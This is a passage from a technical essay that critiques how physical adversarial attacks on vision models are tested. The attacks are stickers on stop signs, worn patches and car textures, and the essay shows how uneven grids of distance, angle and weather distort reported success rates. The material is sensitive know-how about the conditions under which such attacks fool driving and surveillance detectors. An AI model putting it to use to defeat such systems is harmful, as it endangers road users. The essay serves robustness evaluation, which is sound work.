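The paper gives this attack an overall success rate of 71.2%, the highest of the five. That equals the share of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the altered sign, averaged over all nine distance bands, including five where it never found the clean sign. The same calculation for the clean sign gives 66.4%, so the alteration accounts for only about 5 percentage points. In the two bands where YOLOv2 always found the clean sign, the attack's average success rate is 26%.

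This doesn't undermine the paper's main finding, that the attacks failed to make the car run the stop sign. If anything, it makes the attacks look weaker. But at some speeds a car needs to see a sign from 45 metres, and YOLOv2 in this set-up could not find one at 20 metres. The distances and angles at which a car must see a sign therefore have to be considered together with the range at which the detector can recognise an unaltered one.

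The limit also depends on the model. On the same road, YOLOv3 detected the clean sign in every frame up to 20 metres. A tester comparing several detectors can photograph the whole approach and then report the distances at which each one recognises the clean sign.

### Why do steep angles occur mainly at short distances?

On a straight road, a car passes a sign instead of driving into it. If the sign faces straight down the road and stands a sideways distance *s* from the camera's path, the viewing angle at a distance *d* along the line of sight is

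$$\theta = \arcsin\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)$$

The angle is small when the sign is far away and grows quickly as the car draws level with it. Turning the formula round gives *s* = *d* sin *θ*, the sideways offset implied by any position in a sweep. This table applies it to the steepest angle that Eykholt and colleagues used at each distance, and compares their angles with those of signs 5 and 12 feet from the camera's path:

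| Distance | Steepest angle tested | Implied offset | Angle to a sign 5 feet to the side | Angle to a sign 12 feet to the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 feet | 60 degrees | 4.3 feet | 90 degrees | Cannot occur |
| 10 feet | 30 degrees | 5.0 feet | 30 degrees | Cannot occur |
| 15 feet | 15 degrees | 3.9 feet | 19 degrees | 53 degrees |
| 20 feet | 15 degrees | 5.2 feet | 14 degrees | 37 degrees |
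| 25 feet | 0 degrees | 0 feet | 12 degrees | 29 degrees |
| 30 feet | 0 degrees | 0 feet | 10 degrees | 24 degrees |
| 40 feet | 0 degrees | 0 feet | 7 degrees | 17 degrees |

From 5 to 20 feet, the steepest angle tested at each distance implies a sideways offset of roughly 4 to 5 feet from the sign. The uneven grid therefore resembles the views from a car driving straight past a sign, which partly justifies testing steep angles only at close range. That justification is an inference, since Eykholt and colleagues don't give it. They also don't say whether they measured distance along the line of sight, as these offsets assume. If they measured it straight out from the sign's face, the offsets would range from 4 to 8.7 feet, and the match would be much looser.

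The defence also has limits. With the camera in the middle of a car 6 feet wide, an offset of 5 feet would put the centre of the sign only 2 feet from the side of the car. Many signs stand further from traffic. If a sign is 12 feet to the side of the camera, the viewing angle is already 17 degrees at 40 feet, where the sweep has only a head-on photograph. Eykholt and colleagues' own reasons for varying the angle include turns and curves, which can produce steep angles at much longer distances.

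Wang, Luo and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for driving straight at a stop sign and rotating it to imitate a change of view. This can produce combinations of distance and angle that seldom occur on a road. They instead kept the sign at the roadside and filmed along the direction of travel, so the angle changed with distance as it would for a passing car. But their data, like any from a moving camera, can't separate the effect of distance from that of angle.

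### Is 30 degrees enough?

A limit of 30 degrees to either side is common, and Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation Against Physical-World Attacks*, say that it covers the most common situations. They studied models that estimate how far away everything in a single picture is. An adversarial pattern on the back of a car can make such a model place the car much further away than it is. The researchers trained models to resist these attacks by simulating them, and they chose the 30-degree limit for the views used in that training rather than for a series of test photographs.

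They report no measurements of how often each angle occurs, but the roadside calculation makes the claim plausible for a straight approach. A sign 12 feet to the side stays within 30 degrees until the camera is 24 feet away. At 30 mph, the car reaches the sign about half a second later.

The researchers also compared training ranges. Against one type of simulated attack, the average error in estimated distance was 0.271 metres after training on head-on views alone, 0.251 metres after training on angles of up to 30 degrees, and 0.249 metres after training on angles of up to 40 degrees. The extra 10 degrees made almost no difference, but their standard evaluation stopped at 30 degrees, so it could not have detected any advantage at steeper angles.

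Distance mattered more. Cheng, Liang and colleagues trained models on ranges that all began at 5 metres and ended at 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 metres, then tested each model from 5 to 30 metres. Training from 5 to 10 metres gave the best protection. They explain that a distant object covers few pixels, so simulated attacks at that distance are weak and add little to the training, while training at 5 metres alone doesn't prepare the model for patterns of other sizes. Copying a training range into a test sweep could therefore leave out most of the distances at which the model has to work.

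### A worn patch at 0.5 to 1.5 metres

Yan and colleagues describe the three distances they tested as typical of near, medium and far views in surveillance. Their 24-centimetre patch worked best at the two longer distances and when the wearer faced the camera. They describe the results at 30 degrees to either side as acceptable, and conclude that the attack is effective and relatively stable in physical environments.

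The distances in Yan and colleagues' sweep are too short to support this for most surveillance cameras. A patch worn 1.3 metres above the floor is at least 1.7 metres from a camera at the 3-metre height used indoors for *AdvSerial*, even when the wearer stands directly beneath it. Every distance in the sweep is shorter than that. The range would suit a camera at chest height beside a door.

At such short distances the camera may also see only part of the person. With the imaginary 1,000-pixel camera used earlier, a picture 720 pixels high would cover only 36 centimetres of the wearer's body at half a metre, and the patch would fill two-thirds of that height. A detector might struggle to recognise a person from such a picture even without a patch. Yan and colleagues report that the detector reliably found people without patches in ordinary scenes, but they do not give the detection rate without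 a patch at each position in the sweep.

The sweep also stops where the attack is strongest, so it can't show where the patch begins to fail. At 10 metres the patch would be 24 pixels wide in the imaginary camera, compared with 160 at 1.5 metres. The researchers also tested the patch in offices and corridors and say the detector failed completely there, but they give no distances or counts.

### Prints at 10 to 20 centimetres

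Wang, Chou and colleagues studied altered photographs of everyday things, so there was no obvious real camera position to copy. They printed 100 of them on paper 10 centimetres square and photographed them with a phone, then ran twelve classifiers on the results. Three of these were the models they had used to compute the alterations. They compared their own method with four earlier ones, counting only the chosen wrong label as a success. These are the average rates against the three known models:

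| Method | 10 cm | 15 cm | 20 cm | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own method | 83% | 78% | 74% | 9 |
| CleanSheet | 46% | 43% | 37% | 9 |
| RFLA | 45% | 38% | 34% | 11 |
| TPA | 45% | 41% | 36% | 9 |
| Copy/Paste | 41% | 36% | 30% | 11 |

The new method was the strongest at all three distances, and it lost the smallest share of its initial success. Its success rate against the other nine models fell from 44% to 38%. The researchers describe RFLA and CleanSheet as sensitive to distance and angle, and TPA and Copy/Paste as more robust. The distance results don't support that contrast, because Copy/Paste lost as many points as RFLA, and TPA lost as many as CleanSheet.

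They also claim that their method is the most robust of the five. That may be true within this range, but the range is very narrow. Distance only doubled, whereas it changed eightfold in the road-sign sweep. A 10-centimetre print at 20 centimetres looks as large as a stop sign at 5 feet, so their furthest condition is equivalent to the nearest one that Eykholt and colleagues used.

Angle had a larger effect. At 45 degrees, the success rate against the nine other models was 22%, half the rate at 10 centimetres in the distance test. The researchers present this as good performance under a difficult condition, and it was higher than the 8% for Copy/Paste and 5% for TPA. But nearly four in five attempts still failed at an angle that a passing car or pedestrian could easily produce.

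At 10 centimetres, the shortest distance, the twelve classifiers labelled 56% to 68% of the clean photographs correctly, compared with 70% to 79% of the digital originals. Without clean rates at 15 and 20 centimetres, it is hard to tell how much of the decline at those distances came from the photographs becoming harder to classify in general.

### A scale-model car

D'Urso and colleagues ran a small detector, YOLOv5n, on a model car with a camera at the front. They tested three patches made with an image generator to resemble a peacock, a dog and a bear, along with plain white and black squares. They used three patch sizes, three positions on a stop sign and five distances. In each configuration, they recorded the detector's confidence in the stop sign for 15 seconds while the car and the sign stood still.

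The largest patches had the strongest effect. These are the average confidence scores, calculated from the changes that the study reports:

| Distance | Clean sign | White square | Black square | Peacock | Dog | Bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 metres | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 0.38 metres | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.45 metres | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
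| 0.60 metres | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 metres | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the average score falls low enough for the sign to go undetected only at the two shortest distances. At 0.38 metres, the plain squares also lower it that far. At 0.90 metres, the generated patches have almost no effect, and the white square lowers the score more than any of them.

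This range is short but long enough to find where the attack stops working. The detector was most confident about the clean sign at 0.90 metres, so the attack's weak results at that distance are due to the patches, not to difficulty detecting the sign. The results support D'Urso and colleagues' conclusion that the patches work mainly at close range and when they are large, and that plain squares sometimes work equally well. Their claim that the patches reduce confidence "across configurations" is too broad, because some small and medium patches slightly raised it.

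The distances are harder to interpret for a full-size car. The study doesn't give the size of the sign, but it reports that the largest patch filled about 14% of the camera's picture at 0.30 metres. In a 1,280 by 720 pixel picture from the imaginary camera, an entire full-size stop sign would have to be about 1.9 metres away to fill that much. At 0.45 metres, where the effect had already weakened, the patch would fill about as much of the picture as a full-size sign at 2.9 metres. If a real patch behaved the same way, an approaching car would have a clear view of the sign until the last few metres. D'Urso and colleagues plan to test this directly by having the model car brake when it detects the sign and measuring how the patches change the detection distance and the stopping error.

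## How can a sparse or hand-picked grid mislead?

After settling the range, a tester still has to decide where inside it to take the photographs. That choice can change the attack success rate even if the object, the camera and the model stay the same, because the rate is an average and the grid sets its weights:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \sum_{c} w_c\,s_c, \qquad \sum_{c} w_c = 1$$

Here *s_c* is the success rate in condition *c*, and *w_c* is the share of the eligible photographs that the tester took in that condition. A tester who takes half of the photographs head-on gives head-on views half of the weight, however often a real camera would capture the object head-on.

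### One set of stickers, three success rates

Eykholt and colleagues published the classifier's answer for every position in their sweep, so anyone can try other weights. These are the answers for the stop sign with the "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers, which were meant to produce "Speed Limit 45":

| Distance | 0 degrees | 15 degrees | 30 degrees | 45 degrees | 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 feet | Stop | Stop | Speed Limit 45 | Yield | Stop |
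| 10 feet | Speed Limit 45 | Speed Limit 45 | Stop | not tested | not tested |
| 15 feet | Speed Limit 45 | Speed Limit 45 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 20 feet | Speed Limit 45 | Speed Limit 45 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 25 feet | Speed Limit 45 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 30 feet | Speed Limit 45 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
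| 40 feet | Speed Limit 45 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The attack succeeded at 10 of 15 positions, or 67%. Five of the 15 photographs were taken from 5 feet, the one distance at which the stickers nearly always failed, so that distance has a third of the weight in the success rate. Seven were taken head-on, which gives that angle almost half.

Suppose we instead work out a success rate for each distance and average the seven rates. The result is 84%. If we do the same with the five angles, it is 42%. Eykholt and colleagues report only the first column of the next table. The other two columns are fresh arithmetic on their published answers:

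| Alteration | Every photograph counts equally | Every distance counts equally | Every angle counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers | 67% | 84% | 42% |
| Abstract stickers, German-sign classifier | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| Right-turn poster | 73% | 75% | 62% |

The remaining two alterations succeeded at all 15 positions, so they score 100% under any weights.

The right weights depend on what the tester wants to know, so none of these columns gives the true success rate. A car at a steady speed spends equal time on equal lengths of road, so we could weight each distance by the stretch of road nearest to it. The "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers then score about 90%. Counting every angle equally might suit a camera that could be anywhere around the sign, but the average then depends heavily on very few photographs. The single photograph at 60 degrees counts as much as all seven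 head-on ones together, so a different result for that photograph would change the average by 20 percentage points.

Reweighting also can't supply results for positions that nobody photographed. A full grid of these distances and angles has 35 conditions, 20 of which are missing. The "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers' success rate over the full grid could be anywhere from 10 of 35 (29%), if they failed in all 20, to 30 of 35 (86%), if they succeeded in all 20. Even the abstract stickers that scored 15 of 15 on the American-sign classifier could have a rate as low as 43%.

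Most of the missing conditions combine a long distance with a steep angle, which a car seldom encounters when driving straight past a roadside sign. A tester who cares only about cars driving straight past can reasonably leave those conditions out, provided the claim is limited to that case.

### A trend created by the gaps

An uneven grid can also produce a misleading trend. The "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers have a success rate of 86% at 0 degrees, 75% at 15, 50% at 30, and zero at 45 and 60, so they appear to lose their effect steadily as the camera moves to the side.

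The photographs at 45 and 60 degrees were both taken from 5 feet, where the stickers also failed head-on and at 15 degrees. At the other distances, the stickers succeeded in all six head-on photographs and all three at 15 degrees, and failed in the only one at 30 degrees. That one photograph is the only evidence that angle matters, and in it the classifier's confidence was 0.34 for "Stop" and 0.26 for "Speed Limit 45".

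Distance and angle changed together, so the averages for each angle partly measure distance, a problem statisticians call confounding. The stickers might work well at 60 degrees from 20 feet, and the results in the table can't rule that out.

### Is it safe to fill in the gaps?

An attack that works at two neighbouring positions can fail between them. At 10 feet, the abstract stickers made the German-sign classifier give the target answer at 0 degrees, with a confidence of 0.98, and at 30 degrees, with a confidence of 0.77. At 15 degrees, the classifier answered "Stop" with a confidence of 0.75.

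The effect of distance was no more predictable. At 15 degrees, the same stickers worked from 5 feet, failed from 10 and 15 feet, and worked again from 20 feet. The classifier's confidence was high both when the attack failed at 15 feet (0.90 for "Stop") and when it worked at 20 feet (0.97 for the target answer). The microwave sticker failed at 15 feet but worked at 10 and 20 feet.

Eykholt and colleagues took one photograph of the altered object per position and didn't control the light, so these reversals might mean that the stickers stop working in a narrow range of views, or that a passing change in the light or the crop spoiled one picture. Repeated photographs at the same position would help distinguish these explanations. A finer grid with one photograph per position might just produce more unexplained reversals.

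Some gaps are certainly real. The cat picture that Athalye and Sutskever computed for five magnifications failed at magnifications between them, and the test ran entirely in software, without camera noise or changes of light. Bagley and colleagues also found large spikes as they moved the camera, although their cardboard figures stood in a laboratory with controlled lighting. Because a model's answer can change abruptly, a tester can't safely interpolate success between photographed positions, as they could the width of an object in the image, which changes smoothly with distance and angle.

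### Mapping where a patch works

*AdvScene* proposes mapping a patch's operational envelope instead of reducing its performance to one figure. In symbols, the envelope is

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

where *θ* is one viewing condition, *Θ* is the set of conditions under study, and *S*(*θ*) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Nine numbers describe each condition. Three give the direction in which the camera points, three give its position relative to the object, and three describe the zoom and any sideways or vertical shift of the image. Lighting is not among them.

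The success rate from a sweep is then the share of the grid's weight that falls inside the envelope, so the same patch can have different rates on different grids.

Nobody can photograph every view, so the researchers use ordinary photographs to rebuild real scenes on a computer. They use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that software can draw from new positions. They compute a patch for one view, called the anchor view, and attach the patch to the object's surface in the reconstruction. The patch then stays the same while the software draws the scene from other positions.

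The researchers checked this method on seven real objects: three road signs, a laptop, a binder, a book and an envelope. The seven scenes averaged about 305 images each. They stuck the printed patches to the objects, photographed them from many positions, and rendered each reconstruction from the same positions. An attack succeeded if an image classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

They also tried a common shortcut, an overlay, which warps the flat patch in software and pastes it onto a picture of the clean scene. These are the success rates in the real photographs and in the two simulations:

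| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Overlay | *AdvScene* reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 metre | Under 15 degrees | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 metre | 15 to 45 degrees | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 metre | 45 degrees or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 metres | Under 15 degrees | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 metres | 15 to 45 degrees | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
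| 1 to 3 metres | 45 degrees or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 metres or more | Under 15 degrees | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| 3 metres or more | 15 to 45 degrees | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All photographs | All angles | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The patches succeeded in 45.26% of the real photographs overall, but the success rates for the eight groups ranged from 0.19% to 66.89%, and none was within 3 percentage points of the overall rate.

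### Nearly right on average

Overall, the overlay is a fairly good substitute for real photographs, with a success rate only 6.5 points too high (bottom row). But in close views from 45 degrees or more, it predicted a success rate of about 60% for patches that almost never worked. *AdvScene* attributes this to the way the overlay keeps the patch's front-facing appearance, which a real patch loses when the camera sees it from the side.

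The overlay was too high in two groups and too low in the other six, so its errors partly cancelled out. Its average absolute error across the eight groups was 19 points, with each group weighted equally.

The same cancellation makes the reconstruction look better than it is. The researchers report that it was 99.30% consistent with the real photographs, a score they calculate by subtracting the gap between the two overall rates from 100%. A program that ignored the pictures and declared success at random 45.26% of the time should score almost 100% on the same measure. Group by group, the reconstruction was off by an average of 6.3 points, which is much less than the overlay's error but much more than the overall gap of 0.7 points.

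Most of that error is at 3 metres or more, where the reconstruction overestimated success by 15 to 17 points. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. They sensibly base their later conclusions on shorter distances, but their map of the envelope is still least reliable at the distances where the real patches worked in only 20% to 25% of photographs.

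### Were the groups comparable?

The table can't show how much of the variation comes from distance and angle, because the researchers don't report how many photographs or which objects each group contains. The simple average of the eight real success rates is 39.3%, but the average over all photographs is 45.26%, so the groups can't have been equal in size, and those with higher success rates must have tended to contain more photographs.

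The group of close views from 45 degrees or more must contain at least 513 photographs, because its success rate is 0.19% and one success among fewer photographs would round to 0.20% or more. If the seven scenes supplied about 2,135 photographs of patched objects, this group made up at least 24% of them, compared with 12.5% under an even split across groups.

The mix of objects may matter more than the group sizes. At 45 degrees or more, success rose from 0.19% within 1 metre to 66.89% between 1 and 3 metres. Moving back makes a patch smaller in the image, so a rise this large is surprising. The close group may have consisted mostly of small objects with weak patches, such as the envelope, while the farther group contained more road signs. Or the researchers might have computed some patches for an anchor view that was itself at a steep angle. Separate results for each object would show whether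 either explanation is right.

There is also no group for distances of 3 metres or more at angles of 45 degrees or more. Including one could put the simple average anywhere from 35% to 46%.

### Larger sweeps around the anchor view

The researchers then examined 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from many sides, and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from Waymo, a self-driving car company. They varied each of the nine viewing factors separately, using 91 values and three slightly different versions of each value, for a total of 2,457 views per scene.

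In the CO3D scenes, targeted attacks succeeded most often near the anchor view, and their success rate dropped sharply as the camera moved away. Attacks that only had to cause a wrong answer, or that hid the object from a detector, worked over a wider range of views. For these attacks, the researchers subtracted the failure rate without a patch from the failure rate with one.

Rolling the camera around its line of sight had little effect, because the patch kept its size and shape in the image. Zooming in strengthened the attack up to a point, and zooming out weakened it.

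In the driving scenes, the envelopes were lopsided. The anchor view of a roadside sign was not head-on, so moving the camera one way could give a better view of the patch, while moving it the other way made the patch narrower or pushed it towards the edge of the picture. Testing only one side of such a sign could therefore give a much better or worse result than testing the other. The envelope's shape also differed between the two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR.

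These sweeps show more detail than any of the photographic grids described so far, but they are simulations and omit changes in light, weather and motion blur.

### Varying one factor at a time

The 2,457 views have a less obvious limit. Apart from small random variations, the camera is either further away than in the anchor view or further round to the side, but never both.

Suppose a patch works only if its image is at least a third as wide as in a head-on anchor view. Doubling the distance or turning the patch 60 degrees halves the width, so the patch still works after either change. Making both changes reduces the width to a quarter, and the patch fails. A tester who varied distance and angle separately would record only successes.

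The gap grows with every factor. A full grid of nine factors with 91 values each would have about 4 × 10¹⁷ conditions, so the researchers had to leave out almost all of it. The views they kept differ from the anchor view in only one factor, while real cameras usually differ from it in several at once. The single-factor curves therefore probably make the envelope look larger than it is.

In the real photographs from *AdvScene*, the effect of angle differed with distance. Within 1 metre, success fell from 63% to 30% and then to almost nothing as the angle increased. Between 1 and 3 metres, it fell from 61% to 49% and then rose to 67%. Testing a range of angles only at the shorter distance would suggest that these patches are useless from the side, while testing only at the longer distance would suggest that angle hardly matters. The mix of objects may explain part of the difference.

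In a simulated test for *AngleRoCL*, the effect of distance depended on the type of patch. The researchers averaged success over many angles at two distances, where the patch filled about 30% and about 5% of the scene. At the greater distance, the average for the original patches fell by only 4.39 percentage points, from 91.73%, while patches that the study calls shape-related lost 60.5% of their average success. A test at only the closer distance would have missed this difference.

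Bagley and colleagues likewise report distance, horizontal angle and elevation as separate sweeps, so their results can show that a patch works at 9 metres and that it works at 45 degrees, but not that it works at that distance and angle combined.

### Nine kinds of weather from one camera

Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) show in *ALLUDE* how much a second factor can change an apparently excellent result. They used a driving simulator to cover a car with patterned textures and ran the detector DETR on the images. They tested one texture of their own, three from earlier studies, a random texture and an unaltered car.

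Their own texture hid the car completely in nine kinds of weather and light, from clear noon to heavy fog, and so did one of the earlier textures, RAUCA. All nine pictures of the weather came from one raised, fixed camera position. The researchers then kept the weather at clear noon and changed the camera. These are the detector's average precision scores, where 1.00 means that it found the car reliably and 0.00 that it never did:

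| Texture | Fixed, raised camera | Fixed camera in front | Flyover | Close orbit | Wide orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered car | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Random texture | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| The researchers' own | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

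The two textures that worked in all nine kinds of weather failed much more often once the camera moved around the car. The researchers' own texture did worse than the random one on the flyover and the close orbit.

In the weather tests, the random texture lowered the detector's score to 0.10 or less in five of the nine conditions, including dusk and night, so only the other four give much evidence that the optimised pattern itself hid the car.

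Five camera paths and nine kinds of weather make 45 combinations, of which the researchers tested 13. They did not test any texture from a moving camera in rain, fog or darkness. Their results therefore show how each texture responds to weather from one position and to camera movement at noon, but not how it responds when both change.

### Testing where the pattern should work best

A tester can also get a high score by staying close to the conditions the pattern was made for. In *AdvScene*, patches computed without expectation over transformation almost never succeeded once the distance or angle changed. Simulating large geometric changes considerably widened the range of views in which patches worked, but simulating only blur or camera defects left success close to zero in most views. A test that used only the anchor view could not have shown these differences.

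A grid can also mislead if it covers only one scene. In one test, moving a patch from the scene it was made for to other scenes with the same kind of object reduced targeted success almost to the rate without a patch. The patches in this test were computed from a single view in one scene, so others may transfer better. Still, results from a full grid of distances and angles around one book on one desk may be a poor guide to results for another book elsewhere.

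Test photographs can also resemble the photographs used to compute the attack in ways that a list of distances and angles does not show. Eykholt and colleagues cropped their test photographs to match the ones they had used to compute their stickers, and the targeted attack succeeded less often when they loosened the crops.

In a separate part of *ALLUDE*, Phute and colleagues computed a new texture for each of 100 simulated set-ups and tested it in the same set-up. Weather made no statistically significant difference to success. This shows that a working texture can be computed for many kinds of weather, but not that a texture made for noon still works in fog, because the experiment tested each texture only in the weather it was made for. When the researchers kept each texture fixed, the detector's score for FCA ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 across the nine conditions.

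The experiment also shows how leaving out difficult conditions changes the result. The detector never found the unaltered object in 14 of the 100 set-ups, so the researchers excluded them and reported success in 40 of the remaining 86, or 46.5%. Excluding them is the right way to measure what the texture adds. But someone who wants to know how often the system misses the object needs to include those 14 failures, which makes 54 misses in 100. Counting the 14 as failed attacks would instead give 40 successes in 100. Readers can't tell from a single percentage which of these choices the tester made.

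In this experiment, the attack succeeded in 78% of the eligible set-ups with a raised, fixed camera and in 20% with a flyover. Phute and colleagues conclude that fixed cameras are the easiest to attack, but success with a fixed camera in front of the object was only 41%, lower than the 65% for a close orbit and the 45% for a wide one. There were fewer than 20 set-ups per camera path on average, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A more accurate conclusion is that results from the raised, fixed camera greatly overstated how well the attacks worked with other camera paths.

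Comparisons between physical attacks can also mislead because, as Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *PADetBench*, camera angles and shadows often differ between the photographs being compared. If the tester photographs one patch mostly from the front and another mostly from the side, the difference in their scores may come from the viewing angle. Lian and colleagues used a simulator to test every attack from the same views, which removes this problem but replaces real photographs with simulated ones.

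### When are a few successes enough?

A security researcher might reply that these problems matter little, because showing that an attack works somewhere is enough to prove it is possible. Eykholt and colleagues drew the modest conclusion that defences should not rely on physical variation to destroy adversarial patterns, and ten controlled successes at different distances support that as well as a thousand would. An attacker may also know exactly where a camera is, and someone who wants to get past only that camera needs to know the success rate at its position rather than the average over all positions.

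This reply is correct, provided the tester has clean controls. But a claim that an attack exists is much weaker than a claim that it is robust or works 80% of the time, and the stronger claims depend on the grid.

A few successful photographs may also not be enough to fool a car that takes a majority vote over several frames. If the car used nine independent frames, an attack that succeeds in 40% of frames would fool it 27% of the time, and one that succeeds in 80% would fool it 98% of the time.

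Real frames are not independent because neighbouring ones show almost the same view. Successes and failures tend to come in runs, so the outcome depends on where the successes fall as well as how many there are. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) recommends that attack studies report how long the effect persists.

A thin grid can also make an attack look weaker than it is. The "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers, for example, succeeded at nine of the ten positions 10 feet or more away, but five photographs from 5 feet reduced their published score to 67%. The FCA texture had no effect on the detector in images from the raised, fixed camera at noon, but it nearly halved the detector's score from the front.

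A small test might miss all the conditions in which an object works. If a patch works in 10% of conditions and a tester chooses 15 of them at random, there is about a 21% chance that every photograph will show a failure. Choosing the positions by hand could raise or lower that chance, depending on where the tester expects the patch to work. A small test with no successes is therefore weak evidence that an object is harmless, especially if an attacker can move the object or its wearer to a position the tester never tried.

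## Which conditions are usually left out?

A sweep can cover distance and angle well and still leave out conditions that a real sign or patch regularly faces. Eykholt and colleagues note that lighting and weather can change and that debris can collect on the camera or the sign, but their stationary sweep varies only distance and viewing angle. They used photographs taken in different light to compute their stickers, but did not measure the effect of changing the light.

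*AdvScene* has a similar gap. It varies neither light nor weather, although its researchers write that a physical patch must survive changes in illumination. They argue that viewpoint, distance and the surrounding scene are the most important variables for a flat patch, and say they are not trying to simulate every physical condition.

Several of the physical tests described so far include sun, cloud or night, but none gives a success rate for a print that has spent months outdoors, or for rain, fog or snow. Such weather appears mainly in simulators and image-editing software. These tests are too small a sample to establish with confidence what testers usually leave out, which would require counting the factors varied across many studies.

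Concentrating on distance and angle makes sense for testing a single drive toward a sign. But a sticker may stay on the sign for months, while the weather, the season and the condition of the print all change.

Slower changes such as rain affect a car differently from changes in distance. A car's camera records a sign from many distances within a few seconds, so an attack that fails at one distance may still succeed overall. Rain usually lasts for the whole approach. Suppose a pattern works in every frame on dry days and in none on wet days, and one day in five is wet. Its success rate over all frames is 80%, but on any single approach it works in either every frame or none. A majority vote over several frames can correct scattered errors, but it would not change the result on either kind of day.

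### Rain, snow and dirt

Rain affects the air, the camera and the object. Drops in the air blur or hide small parts of the scene. Drops on the lens or windscreen bend the light and can smear a whole region of the picture. On the object, water forms a smooth film that reflects the sky or a lamp, much like the glossy coating in the earlier poster example. Water also soaks into uncoated paper and cloth and darkens them, because less light scatters back out. Spraying a sign while keeping the camera dry tests only the effects of water on the object.

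Falling snow hides small parts of the scene, but settled snow can cover the object completely. A thin layer is enough to hide a patch on a car roof, while a vertical sign may stay mostly clear. Snow on the ground can also cause a camera with automatic exposure to use a shorter exposure, which makes the sign look darker in the picture even if no snow has landed on it.

Dirt and fading alter a printed pattern over time. A thin, even film of dust reduces contrast by lightening black ink and darkening white paper, while splashes of mud add new shapes and edges. Inks fade at different rates in sunlight, so the colours shift as well as weaken. A sweep with a fresh print therefore measures only how the object performs in its first days outdoors. Unaltered signs age too, so the fair control for a pattern that has been outside for six months is an unaltered sign that has been outside for the same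 six months.

Dirt on the lens stays in one part of the picture while the sign moves across the frame, so it may hide the sign for only part of an approach. In a stationary sweep, it could spoil every photograph or none, depending on where the tester places the sign in the frame.

### How much contrast does fog remove?

By the haze formula given earlier, the share of contrast that remains at distance *d* is *e* to the power −*βd*, where *β* is the rate at which the air scatters light. Weather reports give visibility instead of *β*. By a common convention, visibility *V* is the distance at which a black object against the horizon keeps 2% of its contrast, which is roughly the least that a person can see. Setting the exponential to 0.02 at that distance gives

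$$e^{-\beta V} = 0.02 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{\ln 50}{V} \approx \frac{3.91}{V}$$

With a visibility of 100 metres, *β* is about 0.039 per metre. At 40 feet, or 12.2 metres, the remaining contrast is *e* to the power −0.48, or 62%. At 200 feet it is only 9%. Here are the results for three kinds of fog:

| Distance | Visibility 1,000 metres | Visibility 100 metres | Visibility 50 metres |
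|---|---|---|---|
| 5 feet | 99% | 94% | 89% |
| 20 feet | 98% | 79% | 62% |
| 40 feet | 95% | 62% | 39% |
| 100 feet | 89% | 30% | 9% |
| 200 feet | 79% | 9% | 1% |

Repeating the 5-to-40-foot sweep in fog with a visibility of 100 metres would be a fairly mild test, because the sign would keep at least 62% of its contrast at every position. The loss of contrast becomes severe at around 200 feet, the distance road engineers allow for stopping from 30 mph.

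A loss of contrast harms subtle patterns first. If pixel values were proportional to light, this fog would reduce a difference of 200 brightness levels between two colours to about 18 at 200 feet, and a difference of 20 levels to about 2. Software can increase the contrast again, but this also amplifies the sensor's noise.

The fog also removes the same share of contrast from the sign's own letters and border. The formula doesn't predict whether a model will stop responding to the adversarial pattern or to the sign first, so the tester has to photograph both.

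Small prints are a poor substitute for full-size signs in fog. A print 21 centimetres wide at 1.5 metres looks as large as a stop sign at 5.4 metres, but it has only 1.5 metres of fog in front of it. When visibility is 100 metres, the print keeps 94% of its contrast and the full-size sign keeps 81%. At night, headlights also light up the fog between the car and the sign, adding glare that a daytime test would not include.

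### Headlights and retroreflective signs

Most road signs are retroreflective. Tiny glass beads or prisms in their sheeting send the light from a car's headlights back towards the car in a narrow cone. A windscreen camera is close enough to the headlights to be inside or near that cone, so the sign looks bright.

For a sign viewed roughly head-on, the luminance is

$$L = R\,E$$

where *E* is the illuminance from the headlights and *R* is the coefficient of retroreflection, which gives the number of nits returned per lux. It varies with the sheeting's grade, colour and age. Suppose a stop sign's white letters return 250 nits per lux and its red background 45. By the formula for matt surfaces, white paper that reflects 80% of the light returns only 0.25 nits per lux, and black ink that reflects 5% returns 0.016.

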